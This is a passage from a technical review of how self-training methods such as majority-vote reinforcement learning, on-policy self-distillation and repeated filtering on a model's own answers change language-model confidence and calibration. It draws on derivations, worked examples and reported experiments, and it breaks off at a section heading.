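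Runs that trained on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable over 600 updates, while runs with 512 or more consistently collapsed. Training on the 40 problems in the AMC23 test improved accuracy on that test and on AIME, and accuracy did not fall later.

But a model that hasn't collapsed can still be badly calibrated. In one run, He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which its original majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 updates, the majority answer was wrong on all 32, and agreement among the model's answers was approaching 100%. Accuracy on other tests still improved. The researchers think training on so few problems changes the model's answers to them without changing its general behaviour much.

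### How problems influence one another

The theorem treats each problem separately, so it can't explain why the number of problems matters. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation based on what the problems share. Suppose every question has two possible answers, + and −, and the model votes with three samples. If it gives + with probability $p$, the average push on the log-odds of + is

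$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

Training on data selected this way always shifts the model towards the answer it currently gives the highest probability. The shift is largest when that probability is 0.79 and shrinks as it approaches 1.

The log-odds for problem $i$ are $z_i = u_i + \lambda v$, where $u_i$ is specific to that problem and $v$ is shared by all problems. The shared part could be a general preference for +, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly it affects each problem. With $N$ problems, each $u_i$ gets only $1/N$ of the training signal, while $v$ gets the signal from all of them.

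Suppose that half the problems favour + and half favour −, and chance moves $v$ slightly towards +. If the favourites have probabilities below 0.79, the problems that favour + now push harder and those that favour − push less, so $v$ moves further towards +. Above 0.79 the effect reverses, because the problems that favour − push harder as they become less certain, and $v$ returns to its starting value.

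Collapse is therefore a race. Each problem becomes more certain of its own answer and eventually leaves the unstable range, but this takes longer when there are more problems. Meanwhile the shared preference grows at a rate that doesn't depend on $N$. The shared preference wins when the number of problems exceeds roughly

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln\bigl[F^\star/F(a)\bigr]}$$

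where $\delta$ is the size of the initial disturbance, $F(a)$ is the push at the model's initial confidence and $F^\star$ is the strongest possible push. As the initial confidence approaches 0.79, $F(a)$ approaches $F^\star$ and the critical number goes to infinity. This is why models that started above that level never collapsed in the simulations.

In one set of simulations, the model's initial favourite answer had a probability of 62% and was right on 80% of problems, so the model was underconfident by 18 points. With fewer than about 536 problems, the model became nearly certain of its original answers but stayed about 80% accurate, so it was overconfident by 20 points. With more problems, it gave the same answer to every problem, and its accuracy fell to 50%, leaving it overconfident by 50 points. A model that starts out confident avoids giving the same answer to every problem, but it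 still becomes overconfident in its original answers.

Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to compare sums of digits. It never collapsed when its design removed the shared direction, and it collapsed again when the direction was added back. But starting out confident no longer reliably prevented collapse. One network with almost no problems in the unstable range still collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding didn't test any pretrained language models, so the theory is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation of the results of He and colleagues.

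### Complete agreement on wrong answers

Training on a small set of problems can also reduce accuracy if the initial majority answers are usually wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, where nearly all the majority answers were wrong from the start. During training, the share of samples giving the majority answer rose towards 100%, while accuracy fell to zero.

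Because the original model was right only 0.8% of the time, accuracy fell very little, and almost all of the added overconfidence came from the rise in agreement. The result also conflicts less with the small-dataset finding of He and colleagues than it first appears to, because their 32 problems with wrong majorities showed the same pattern and the improvement they saw was on other problems.

Taking more samples doesn't help in such cases. Wang and colleagues separate two sources of error. The model's most likely answer may be wrong, or a limited number of samples may happen to favor a different answer. More samples reduce only the second kind. If a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 40% of the time, a majority vote of 33 samples is right about 12% of the time, and a vote of 101 samples about 2%. Wang and colleagues designed a method that updates the model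 more cautiously when the vote is close. It matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test, but it too collapsed on the 2025 AIME with this model.

### The lost signal

Before training, a majority answer is more likely to be wrong when fewer samples agree on it. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them, 90% of its samples agree, and 54 of the majority answers are right. On the other 40, half of its samples agree, and 20 of the majority answers are right. The model is calibrated because agreement matches accuracy in both groups. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 74%, and its AUROC is 0.75. A developer who can check only 40 answers by hand can choose the 40 with low agreement, which contain 20 of the 26 errors.

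If training then makes all the samples agree without changing any majority answer, accuracy stays at 74%. But confidence rises to 100% on every question, ECE rises from 0 to 0.26, and AUROC falls to 0.5. Because every answer has the same confidence, changing the temperature can't help identify which ones to check.

Some of the ranking may survive in the exact probabilities. The theorem's idealised updates multiply every problem's odds by the same factor, so they don't change the order. After ten rounds with $\beta = 1$, a sample would disagree with the majority about once in 200,000 attempts on the easier questions and once in 22,000 on the harder ones. That difference is too small to detect with 32 samples, and for long solutions the exact probability of an answer is usually impractical to compute. In Ding's model even this difference shrinks over time, because the updates weaken as a problem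 nears certainty and the less certain problems catch up.

The loss also affects methods that use agreement to reject bad labels. Yan and colleagues accept a majority answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. They also penalise answers that are both rare and unusually uncertain. With 32 samples per question, their method raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 2025 AIME to 26.9%, compared with 16.8% for TTRL. The acceptance rule is most useful early in training, because once training has pushed agreement well above the threshold, wrong answers pass as easily as right ones, much as overconfident pseudo-labels pass the threshold in FixMatch.

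### When the first majority is usually right

Voting can still be a good training signal. Wang and colleagues also ran TTRL on all 30 of their combinations of model and test, and reported results for the final model rather than the best one during training. Accuracy ended above its starting level in 23 cases and below it in four, and training collapsed in the other three. Most of the gain seems to come from making the original majority answers more reliable. After majority-vote training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solved about 90% of the problems its initial vote had solved on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and some new ones.

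If confidence is measured by how often a model's samples agree, a model whose samples always agree is overconfident by its error rate. After TTRL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 83.4% of the time on MATH-500 and 40.2% on the 2024 AIME. If its samples agreed completely, it would be overconfident by about 17 points on MATH-500 and 60 on the AIME.

Some training towards agreement could improve calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found some base models to be underconfident on school mathematics, and rewarding agreement would at first raise these models' confidence towards their accuracy. But the reward keeps rising after confidence has passed accuracy, so a developer needs at least a few problems with known answers to tell when to stop.

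### A confidence reward that lowered calibration error

The main evidence on the other side comes from *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues, 2025). Its method, RLSF, also trains a model using the model's own confidence, without true answers. A frozen copy of the model writes ten solutions to every question, each starting with a different token. A solution's confidence is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens at each position, averaged over the final answer. RLSF ranks the ten solutions by this confidence and uses the rankings as if they were human preferences.

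One version trains a separate reward model on the rankings and then uses PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The other uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the rankings without a reward model. The table shows accuracy and ECE, both in per cent.

| Model and test | Accuracy, before → PPO | ECE before | ECE after PPO | ECE after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
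| Qwen 2.5 7B, MultiArith | 79.4 → 78.1 | 20.8 | 18.4 | 25.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | 53.7 → 58.6 | 42.9 | 41.9 | 38.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MultiArith | 98.1 → 98.8 | 7.4 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 85.6 → 88.1 | 12.2 | 12.5 | 17.4 |
| Phi-2, CommonsenseQA | 54.5 → 61.1 | 25.1 | 19.6 | 30.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ARC Easy | 97.0 → 97.0 | 16.1 | 5.1 | 18.8 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) fell in four of six cases with PPO and rose slightly in the other two, but with DPO it rose in five of six. The method can therefore improve calibration, but the result depends heavily on the training algorithm.

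The two largest improvements have fairly simple explanations. On ARC Easy, a test of elementary science, Gemma was already right 97% of the time, so overconfidence could account for at most 3 of its 16 points of ECE. It was mostly underconfident, with a mean confidence of at most 87%, so rewarding confidence was a sensible correction. On CommonsenseQA, Phi-2 became 6.7 points more accurate while its ECE fell by 5.5 points. If all of its calibration error was overconfidence, its mean confidence stayed at about 80%, and its ECE fell because it was right more often.

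The PPO version also differs from repeated voting in ways that should limit the damage. A frozen model produces the rankings only once, so the language model can't raise its reward just by becoming more certain of its current answer. The reward model scores the whole solution, and it may have learned something about good reasoning. On pairs of mathematics solutions ranked by people, the reward models picked the preferred one 76% and 81% of the time, although they hadn't been trained on any human preferences. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate it. Van Niekerk and colleagues warn that RLSF may reinforce confident errors, and that repeated rounds could make a model very confident and badly behaved.

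### Checking the votes with code

A wrong majority can't be detected from the model's own votes alone, so the obvious remedy is outside evidence. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) checks each solution before the vote by having a language model translate it into Python code, which an interpreter then runs. If the result matches the solution's final answer, that solution counts as several votes, typically five, instead of one. For example, if a wrong answer has six votes, none of which pass the check, and the right answer has four, two of which pass, the right answer wins by 12 to 6.

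Checked votes beat TTRL in all 15 comparisons. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the 2024 AIME, accuracy was 20.8% with checked votes and 15.8% with TTRL. The difference was much larger on logic puzzles, where a solver program checked the answers. A small model that started at 52.1% fell to 48.6% with TTRL but rose to 78.5% with checked votes.

The checks don't have to be very accurate to help. In the AIME experiment, the checks were right about only 73% of solutions, so Liao and colleagues give extra weight to solutions that pass instead of discarding the rest. But when the model that wrote the code was too weak, votes weighted this way were less stable than plain votes. Checking had a similar benefit in experiments by He and colleagues on arithmetic puzzles, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. A model that judged its own solutions kept improving and did much better than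 one rewarded for low entropy.

Checking makes the majority more likely to be right, so it should reduce overconfidence by reducing errors. But the reward is still 1 for matching the winning answer and 0 for anything else. On problems where the checks fail or a wrong answer wins anyway, training still pushes the model towards certainty.

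## Does learning from a better-informed copy of the model pass on false certainty?

On-policy self-distillation uses no vote or filter, and its targets are soft, so it avoids the main causes of overconfidence in majority-vote training. But the teacher is given a solution or other help that the student won't have at inference time. A student that copies the teacher's certainty along with its reasoning could end up more confident than it should be.

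The student answers from the question alone, and the teacher gives its probabilities for the next token at each point in that answer. An update then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, and the student writes new answers.

*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of the method, describes the teacher as "the same model, better informed". The standard loss is the reverse KL divergence, which at each position is $\sum_k p_k \ln(p_k/q_k)$ for student probabilities $p$ and teacher probabilities $q$. Suppose that partway through a solution, the student gives "Wait" a probability of 30% and "So" 70%. The teacher, which has information about where the solution is going, gives them 5% and 95%. The update makes "Wait" less likely, and the loss at this position reaches zero only when the student also gives it 5%. The loss does not depend on whether the student needed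 more reasoning at that point.

In Shenfeld and colleagues' version, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), the teacher is given an expert demonstration and asked to answer in its own way. They trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, on medical questions whose demonstrations contained no written-out reasoning. Accuracy rose from 31.2% to 43.7%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same demonstrations lowered it to 23.5%. On other tasks, the gains persisted with up to 128 attempts per question, so SDFT had not simply concentrated probability on a few answers. However, students sometimes copied the teacher's habit of beginning with phrases like "Based on the text...", though only the teacher had a text to refer to.

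*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) presents self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). The student makes several attempts at each question, and the teacher receives feedback in the form of an error message or a successful attempt from the same batch. Across science questions and tool use, SDPO averaged 70.2% accuracy, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, and its answers were up to 11 times shorter.

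### What the student can't see

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Certainty* that this kind of training inevitably makes models overconfident. In their experiments, the model ends each answer with a line such as "Confidence: 0.85", so the student also learns that number from the teacher. Let $\mu(x)$ be the probability that the student answers question $x$ correctly, and $\mu_T(x,z)$ the probability of a correct answer given both $x$ and extra information $z$. A calibrated student would state $\mu(x)$ as its confidence.

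They prove three propositions, starting with the fact that the student can't know what the teacher saw. If $z$ is informative about correctness, no function $g$ of the question alone can always equal $\mu_T$. The best guess under squared error is $\mu(x)$, and some error remains:

$$\min_g \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\mu_T(X,Z)-g(X))^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(\mu_T(X,Z)\mid X)\bigr] > 0$$

For example, suppose an answer has a 90% chance of being correct with one hint and a 10% chance with another, and the two hints are equally common. Without the hint, the student's best estimate is 50%, which has a squared error of 0.16 relative to either probability. But 50% is also its true success rate, so the missing information alone doesn't make it overconfident.

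They also prove that the teacher's entropy is lower on average. If $A$ is the reasoning and answer, and $I(A;Z\mid X)$ is the information that the hint gives about it, then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[H(A\mid X,Z)\bigr] = H(A\mid X) - I(A;Z\mid X) < H(A\mid X)$$

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the student's entropy collapses as well, but this doesn't follow from the inequality. Suppose answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%, the student can't tell which case it is in, and the teacher gives 99% to whichever answer its hint names. The teacher's entropy is only 0.06 nats. If the student learns the average of the teacher's probabilities, it gives A 70% and is calibrated. Training with forward KL has this result. Reverse KL, which swaps the student and teacher in the formula, averages the teacher's log-probabilities instead, so the student gives A 86%.

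In this example, the overconfidence comes from the loss function, reverse KL, which not all of the original methods used in practice. Shenfeld and colleagues got their best results with forward KL, and Hübotter and colleagues used a symmetric measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, to make training more stable.

The remaining proposition is that helpful hints make the target optimistic. Developers choose demonstrations and successful attempts because they help, so on average

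$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mu_T(X,Z)-\mu(X)\bigr] > 0$$

In the tool-choice test of Shenfeld and colleagues, a demonstration raised the model's accuracy from 42% to 100%. If the student adopted 100% as its confidence without improving, it would be 58 points overconfident. This is the strongest of the three arguments, but it doesn't show that training increases overconfidence, because the student's accuracy also rises and its confidence may have been far too high from the start.

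The argument also depends on whether the teacher checks the student's answer against the solution, because overconfidence arises when it doesn't. At the confidence line, the teacher is scoring the student's answer, not its own. If it compared that answer with the solution, it could give 100% to right answers and 0% to wrong ones, and its average confidence would equal the student's true success rate.

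Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, found that teachers are poor at such checking. They showed three Qwen3 models partial mathematics solutions that already contained an error. Even with a full worked solution in the prompt, the models flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of these as wrong. The teacher's confidence in the SDFT experiments of Zhang and colleagues may also have a simpler explanation. The demonstration in their printed tool-use prompt ends with "Confidence: 1.0", which the teacher could have copied.

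### Confidence rose, but accuracy rose more

Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions ("science" below) and on choosing software tools. The gap is mean stated confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model and task | Training | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | none | 89.7% | 31.0% | 58.7 |
| | SDFT | 97.2% | 49.1% | 48.1 |
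| | SDPO | 93.5% | 80.6% | 12.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, tools | none | 97.1% | 64.7% | 32.4 |
| | SDFT | 99.6% | 67.6% | 32.0 |
| | SDPO | 97.3% | 66.2% | 31.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | none | 83.1% | 33.8% | 49.3 |
| | SDFT | 88.2% | 45.2% | 43.0 |
| | SDPO | 94.9% | 63.0% | 31.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tools | none | 91.1% | 54.4% | 36.7 |
| | SDFT | 98.1% | 67.6% | 30.5 |
| | SDPO | 98.5% | 68.0% | 30.5 |

Stated confidence rose in all eight comparisons with the untrained model, but the gap fell in all eight, which contradicts the paper's claim that distillation widened it. The results do support the narrower claim that distillation pushes stated confidence towards 100% and leaves models badly overconfident.

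These results are also a weak test of what distillation does to confidence. On the tool task, Qwen's confidence started at 97.1%, so it could rise by at most 2.9 points, and almost any gain in accuracy would have reduced the gap between the two. Sumit and colleagues avoided this problem by calibrating their model before training it.

The effect on ranking was mixed. Zhang and colleagues measure ranking by the probability that a right answer gets strictly higher confidence than a wrong one, so ties get no credit, unlike in AUROC. SDFT lowered this probability from 0.396 to 0.085 for Qwen on tools, where nearly every answer had the same confidence, and also lowered it for Olmo on science. The probability rose in the other two SDFT cases and in all four SDPO cases.

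The best evidence of false certainty comes from testing models on a task they weren't trained on. After SDFT on tools, Olmo's accuracy on science barely changed (33.8% to 32.9%), but its confidence rose from 83.1% to 90.3%, so the gap between them grew from 49.3 to 57.4 points. The gap also grew in the other three such tests, but by less than one point each. One clear case out of four is suggestive, and it is what you would expect if confidence carries over to new tasks more easily than ability does.

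The paper also describes a "scaling law of miscalibration", in which more capable models remain overconfident. Its results for commercial models on the same chemistry questions don't fit this pattern well. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 71.9% of the time with 99.7% confidence, but Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy and mean confidence were both 83.8%. Since the companies don't fully disclose how they train these models, we can't tell from these results what distillation contributed.

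### Training on the student's own success rate

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose calibration-aware on-policy distillation (CaOPD), which replaces the confidence number and leaves the rest of the training almost unchanged. For each question, the student writes eight answers without help, and a program checks them. The target confidence is the fraction that are correct, so five correct answers give a target of 0.625. Before distillation, this number replaces the confidence stated in both the student's answer and the teacher's extra information. SDPO already samples several answers per question, so adding CaOPD to it takes little extra computation.

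Each cell below gives the result without CaOPD and then with it. "Ranking" is the strict measure described above.

| Model and task | Base method | Accuracy | ECE | Ranking | Gap with CaOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | SDFT | 49.1% → 50.0% | 0.486 → 0.266 | 0.387 → 0.599 | −11.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, tools | SDFT | 67.6% → 70.6% | 0.321 → 0.228 | 0.085 → 0.555 | −0.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | SDFT | 45.2% → 44.8% | 0.429 → 0.176 | 0.397 → 0.568 | +8.1 |
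| Olmo-3-7B, tools | SDFT | 67.6% → 72.1% | 0.304 → 0.177 | 0.503 → 0.580 | +17.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, science | SDPO | 80.6% → 80.3% | 0.157 → 0.141 | 0.571 → 0.669 | −3.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, tools | SDPO | 66.2% → 70.9% | 0.298 → 0.133 | 0.504 → 0.573 | −5.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | SDPO | 63.0% → 64.0% | 0.286 → 0.241 | 0.505 → 0.654 | +22.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tools | SDPO | 68.0% → 67.6% | 0.314 → 0.180 | 0.494 → 0.562 | +11.0 |

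ECE and ranking improved in every case, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.4 points. This is good evidence that a model can learn the teacher's reasoning without also learning the teacher's confidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) also found that a student's stated confidence follows the confidence labels it is trained on.

The result is still not well calibrated. Qwen with SDFT had a gap of only −0.7 points on tools, but its ECE was 0.228, so overconfidence on some answers cancelled underconfidence on others. On science, it was underconfident by 11.8 points. When Olmo was trained with CaOPD on science and then on tools, its confidence on tools was 42.7% and its accuracy was 67.6%, which is underconfident by about 25 points. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stated roughly 30% confidence but was right about 58% of the time. The paper presents this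 as an accurate signal of the model's limits, but the model was underconfident by about 28 points.

CaOPD also transferred poorly in one test. After training on science, Qwen was 95.4% confident on tool-use tasks but right 64.7% of the time, which made it almost as overconfident as it was before any training.

Part of the limitation is that the target is set per question, not per answer. If five of eight answers are right, all eight, right or wrong, get a target of 0.625. The model can learn from this target which questions it finds hard, but not whether a particular answer is wrong.

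### Fewer doubts during reasoning

The teacher also affects what a model writes before it answers. As described earlier, Kim and colleagues found that a reasoning model nearly stopped using words like "wait" and "maybe" when it could see a full solution, and that fine-tuning on such responses greatly reduced its accuracy. They then tested whether on-policy training, where the student writes its own text, avoids the problem.

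Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model with SDPO on about 14,000 mathematics problems. When the teacher copy saw full solutions, the student's accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell by about 40%, while GRPO raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%. Accuracy fell less when the teacher saw a short solution without the long reasoning behind it, but the student still ended below its starting accuracy. Accuracy on the same test also fell for Qwen3-1.7B (by about 46%) and Qwen3-8B in thinking mode (by about 12%).

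The teacher's and student's predictions differed much more than usual at expressions of doubt. The KL divergence between them was up to 6.8 times the average at "Hmm" and about two to four times the average at forms of "wait". Another language model, GPT-5.4, counted an average of 21.4 expressions of uncertainty per response before training, 24.4 after GRPO and 9.2 after SDPO.

To test whether losing these words causes the harm, Kim and colleagues ran GRPO with a penalty for using ten of them, even in correct solutions. Responses got shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than with SDPO. The penalty may not have covered every way of expressing doubt. They also asked the teacher to include as much uncertainty as possible. This raised its use of the ten words from 8.8 to 31.4 per response, still far below the 182.5 it used without seeing a solution. The student's accuracy still dropped substantially.

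Hübotter and colleagues did find gains with SDPO. In chemistry, for example, it brought Qwen3-8B to 80.9%, against 74.5% for GRPO. Kim and colleagues point out, however, that the chemistry questions came from the same six main problem types in training and testing, and that the programming experiment used the same 131 problems for both. A model that has practised a type of problem many times can probably do without expressing doubts, and so write much less.

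They tested this explanation by varying the number of mathematics problems in training from 1 to 512. With 128 or fewer, SDPO quickly reached high scores on the training problems, with responses up to eight times shorter. But the model did worse on unfamiliar problems than before training, and its accuracy fell most when it had trained on the fewest problems. Even after training on the full set of about 14,000, it was less accurate on unfamiliar problems than at the start. With GRPO, results on unfamiliar problems kept improving as the training set grew.

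### Miscalibration or lost checking?

Kim and colleagues didn't compare confidence with accuracy, so their results don't establish whether a model that has stopped saying "maybe" is overconfident. Their closest measure was token entropy, which fell from 0.378 to 0.248 in the DeepSeek model after SDPO but barely changed (0.100 to 0.099) in Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off. The DeepSeek model became less accurate as its entropy fell, which makes overconfidence likely, but token entropy reflects wording as well as confidence in the answer.

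A word like "wait" often introduces a check, after which the model may be justifiably certain of its final answer. In one AIME problem, the task was to count the ways to fill a grid with digits so that both the rows and the columns had the required sums. The model trained with SDPO used the row condition, multiplied 10 × 10 × 10 and answered 1,000. It never checked the column condition, which reduces the answer to 45. The model trained with GRPO checked its work repeatedly and got 45.

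*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* gives more systematic evidence that models lose the habit of checking their work. After fine-tuning on solutions without expressions of doubt, reasoning models corrected their own mistakes less often. The DeepSeek model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 50% to 30%.

Losing the ability to check can cause miscalibration. Suppose a model's first idea is right 60% of the time, checking raises its accuracy to 75%, and it states 75% confidence. If training removes the checking but doesn't change the stated confidence, accuracy falls back to 60% and the model becomes 15 points overconfident. If its confidence also falls to 60%, the model is still calibrated, but it solves fewer problems. CaOPD would correct the confidence in the first case, but it wouldn't restore the checking.

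### Later fixes

Later work supports the idea that the teacher's extra information causes the harm. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026), on-policy distillation harmed thinking models on average only when the teacher saw information the student wouldn't have. This was true whether the teacher was a larger model or a copy of the student. All five thinking models tested under the same training recipe lost accuracy, by 0.8 to 6.4 points.

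The teacher may not need to see the solution to produce these gains. Qiu and Agarwal used a teacher in thinking mode to train a student that answered without a separate thinking stage. In the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, students scored 15.2 and 8.6 points higher, respectively, when the teacher saw only the problem than when it also saw the solution. At 1.7 billion parameters, the difference was too small to be reliable. Leaving out the solution also removes the information gap behind the three propositions, but Qiu and Agarwal compared the students' accuracy, not their calibration.

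Other fixes keep the solution but limit its influence. *Purified OPSD* (2026) estimates what the teacher would predict from the solution without the question, and removes that part of the signal. Its students outperformed the original models and those trained with standard self-distillation, and kept their reflective reasoning. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Thinking Collapse in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) traces the loss of doubt to positions where the student is uncertain how to continue. Blending the teacher's probabilities with the original model's at those positions raised average accuracy by up to 4.1 points over the standard method.

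Too much correction can hurt the student. In *Calibrating Teacher–Student Discrepancy for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the strictest version of the correction filtered out so much of the teacher's signal that the student drifted towards short, high-entropy answers. It performed worse than with no correction. "Calibrating" in the title refers to the teacher's signal, not to confidence.

Few of these studies measure whether confidence matches accuracy. The review *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) found little testing of whether calibration survives distillation into smaller agents. *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (2026) is an exception among the newer training methods. It changes the loss so that tokens the student is already confident about still provide a useful training signal, which lets the teacher correct overconfidence. It reports higher accuracy and lower calibration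 error.

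## How do confidence and calibration change over repeated rounds?

Many self-training procedures run for several rounds, with each round's model generating the next round's data, so a small increase or decrease in confidence can grow. Born-again image classifiers became less certain over ten generations, while language models rewarded for agreeing with their own majority answer became more certain as their accuracy rose and then fell. For models fine-tuned on their own answers, the direction depends on which answers the developer keeps, how the developer samples them, and how many times the model trains on each one.

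### The ten prompts over several rounds

Take the model that can't tell ten prompts apart. Answer A is right for five of them, B for three and C for two, and the model starts with calibrated probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In each round, the developer samples from the current model, keeps every correct sample and trains the model until it fits them. If $f_y$ is the fraction of prompts for which answer $y$ is right, a round multiplies the probability of $y$ by $f_y$ and rescales. After $t$ rounds,

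$$p_t(y) \;\propto\; p_0(y)\,f_y^{\,t} \;=\; p_0(y)^{\,t+1}$$

The last step holds because a calibrated model starts with $p_0(y) = f_y$.

| Round | A | B | C | Confidence in A minus accuracy | Share of samples that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 38% |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 | +0.16 | 42% |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.05 | +0.28 | 45% |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.02 | +0.37 | 47% |
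| 5 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.004 | +0.45 | 49% |

The odds of A against B grow by a factor of 5/3 each round, because A is right for five prompts and B for three. Each round reuses this same evidence, so the model eventually becomes almost certain of A, even though A is right only half the time. Selecting by the model's own current likelihood raises confidence even faster. If each round squares the current probabilities and renormalizes them, confidence in A rises to 0.66, 0.87 and 0.98 over three rounds.

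Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, derive the general version of this pattern. They had in mind image generators whose next training set includes the pictures users picked as favourites. If users choose from many samples and prefer higher reward $r$, each round multiplies the model's distribution by $e^{r}$ and rescales it. Retraining for $t$ rounds then gives the same result as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight $\beta = 1/t$, so each extra round weakens the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^{r}$ keeps rising until its variance vanishes and only the highest-reward outputs are left. In the ten-prompt example, where $e^{r} = f_y$, only A is left.

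The last column of the table could easily mislead a developer. In the ten-prompt example, the pass rate climbs steadily from 38% towards 50%, but the model has learned nothing that distinguishes one prompt from another. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) recommends following pass rates from round to round to see what iteration adds. In *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a feedback loop in which a better model produces more samples that pass the filter, which gives it more training data for the next round. They prove that if the task is neither too hard nor too easy for the starting model, a lower bound on the share of correct samples rises over the rounds and then levels off.

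The best number of rounds depends on where the model starts. A model that begins with a probability of one third on each answer is exactly calibrated after one round and 16 points overconfident after two. A model that initially favors an answer that is usually wrong can take longer. Suppose it gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but A is right for two prompts in the group, B for three and C for five. After two rounds its probabilities are 0.21, 0.28 and 0.52, close to the true rates. A third round raises C to 0.67, which is overconfident. The filtered data doesn't show when correction turns into overconfidence, so the developer has to compare confidence with accuracy on separate questions.

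### Changes that break the pattern

Confidence compounds because each new model generates the next round's data. If the original model generates the data for every round, confidence in A stays at 0.66. Restarting only the weights each round, as STaR and ReST-EM do, doesn't prevent this compounding. *SIGMA* (2026) separates the effects of data and weights by using two series of models. One restarts from the same base model each round, and the other continues from the previous round's weights.

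Training longer on one round's data also differs from running more rounds. As long as the ten-prompt model doesn't memorise individual prompts, extra passes over the first round's data only bring it closer to that round's target of 0.66. A second round raises the target to 0.78.

Keeping one correct answer per prompt, out of many tries, almost stops the growth in confidence. With four tries, confidence in A rises to 0.58, 0.61 and 0.62 over three rounds. With 16 tries, it reaches 0.503 in the first round and then stays at about 0.504, because nearly every prompt gets solved and contributes one answer regardless of the current probabilities. Liu and colleagues measure how unevenly prompts enter the training set by dividing the average prompt's chance of entering by the hardest prompt's chance. In the ten-prompt example, this ratio falls from 1.9 with one try to 1.4 with four and 1.02 with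 16. They use the ratio to guarantee accuracy, but bringing it close to 1 also removes the double counting that causes overconfidence here.

Adding data with true labels limits the damage but doesn't eliminate it. If half of each round's training data has true labels and the other half is the model's own correct samples, confidence in A levels off at 0.63. If only a tenth has true labels, it levels off at 0.90. This fits Ferbach and colleagues' proof that mixing in a fixed share of real data keeps the model within a bounded KL divergence of the reference distribution, even when people curate the rest of the data.

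A real model can also learn to distinguish between prompts, and then its accuracy rises along with its confidence. There is little direct evidence on repeated correctness filtering, and it is mixed. *EpiCaR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) ran three rounds of STaR on six small models. ECE on competition mathematics rose in three models and fell in the other three, and the only large change was a rise from 0.093 to 0.273 in Qwen3-4B.

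### Five rounds on unfiltered answers

If a developer keeps every answer, samples exactly from the model's distribution and trains on each answer once, the average update is zero, but chance can still change the model. An answer missing from one round's sample can disappear for good because the next model isn't trained on it. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model that exactly fits a finite sample each round must eventually put all its probability on one outcome, and that each outcome's chance of being the one that remains equals its original probability. The ten-prompt model would end up certain of A in half of all runs, of B in 30% and of C in 20%. With 3,000 samples per round, this would take thousands of rounds, so it can't explain a clear change after five.

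Sumit and colleagues found a clear change after five rounds. In the standard loop of their Qwen3-1.7B experiment, the model answers each trivia question in at most 32 tokens, sampled at temperature 1 and top-p 0.95. It then trains twice on all of its unchecked answers, and each round starts from the previous round's weights. The researchers ran the loop with three random seeds.

Accuracy barely changed, but confidence ended 4.9 points above it and the most confident answers became less reliable. AUROC fell from 0.711 to 0.704, a change small enough to be noise. Average precision, a ranking measure that gives extra weight to the most confident answers, fell from 0.782 to 0.741, and the drop was statistically clear in each of the three runs. The title *Temperature, Not Knowledge* therefore slightly oversimplifies the result, because a pure change of temperature would leave the most confident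 answers about as reliable as before.

### Where the sharpening came from

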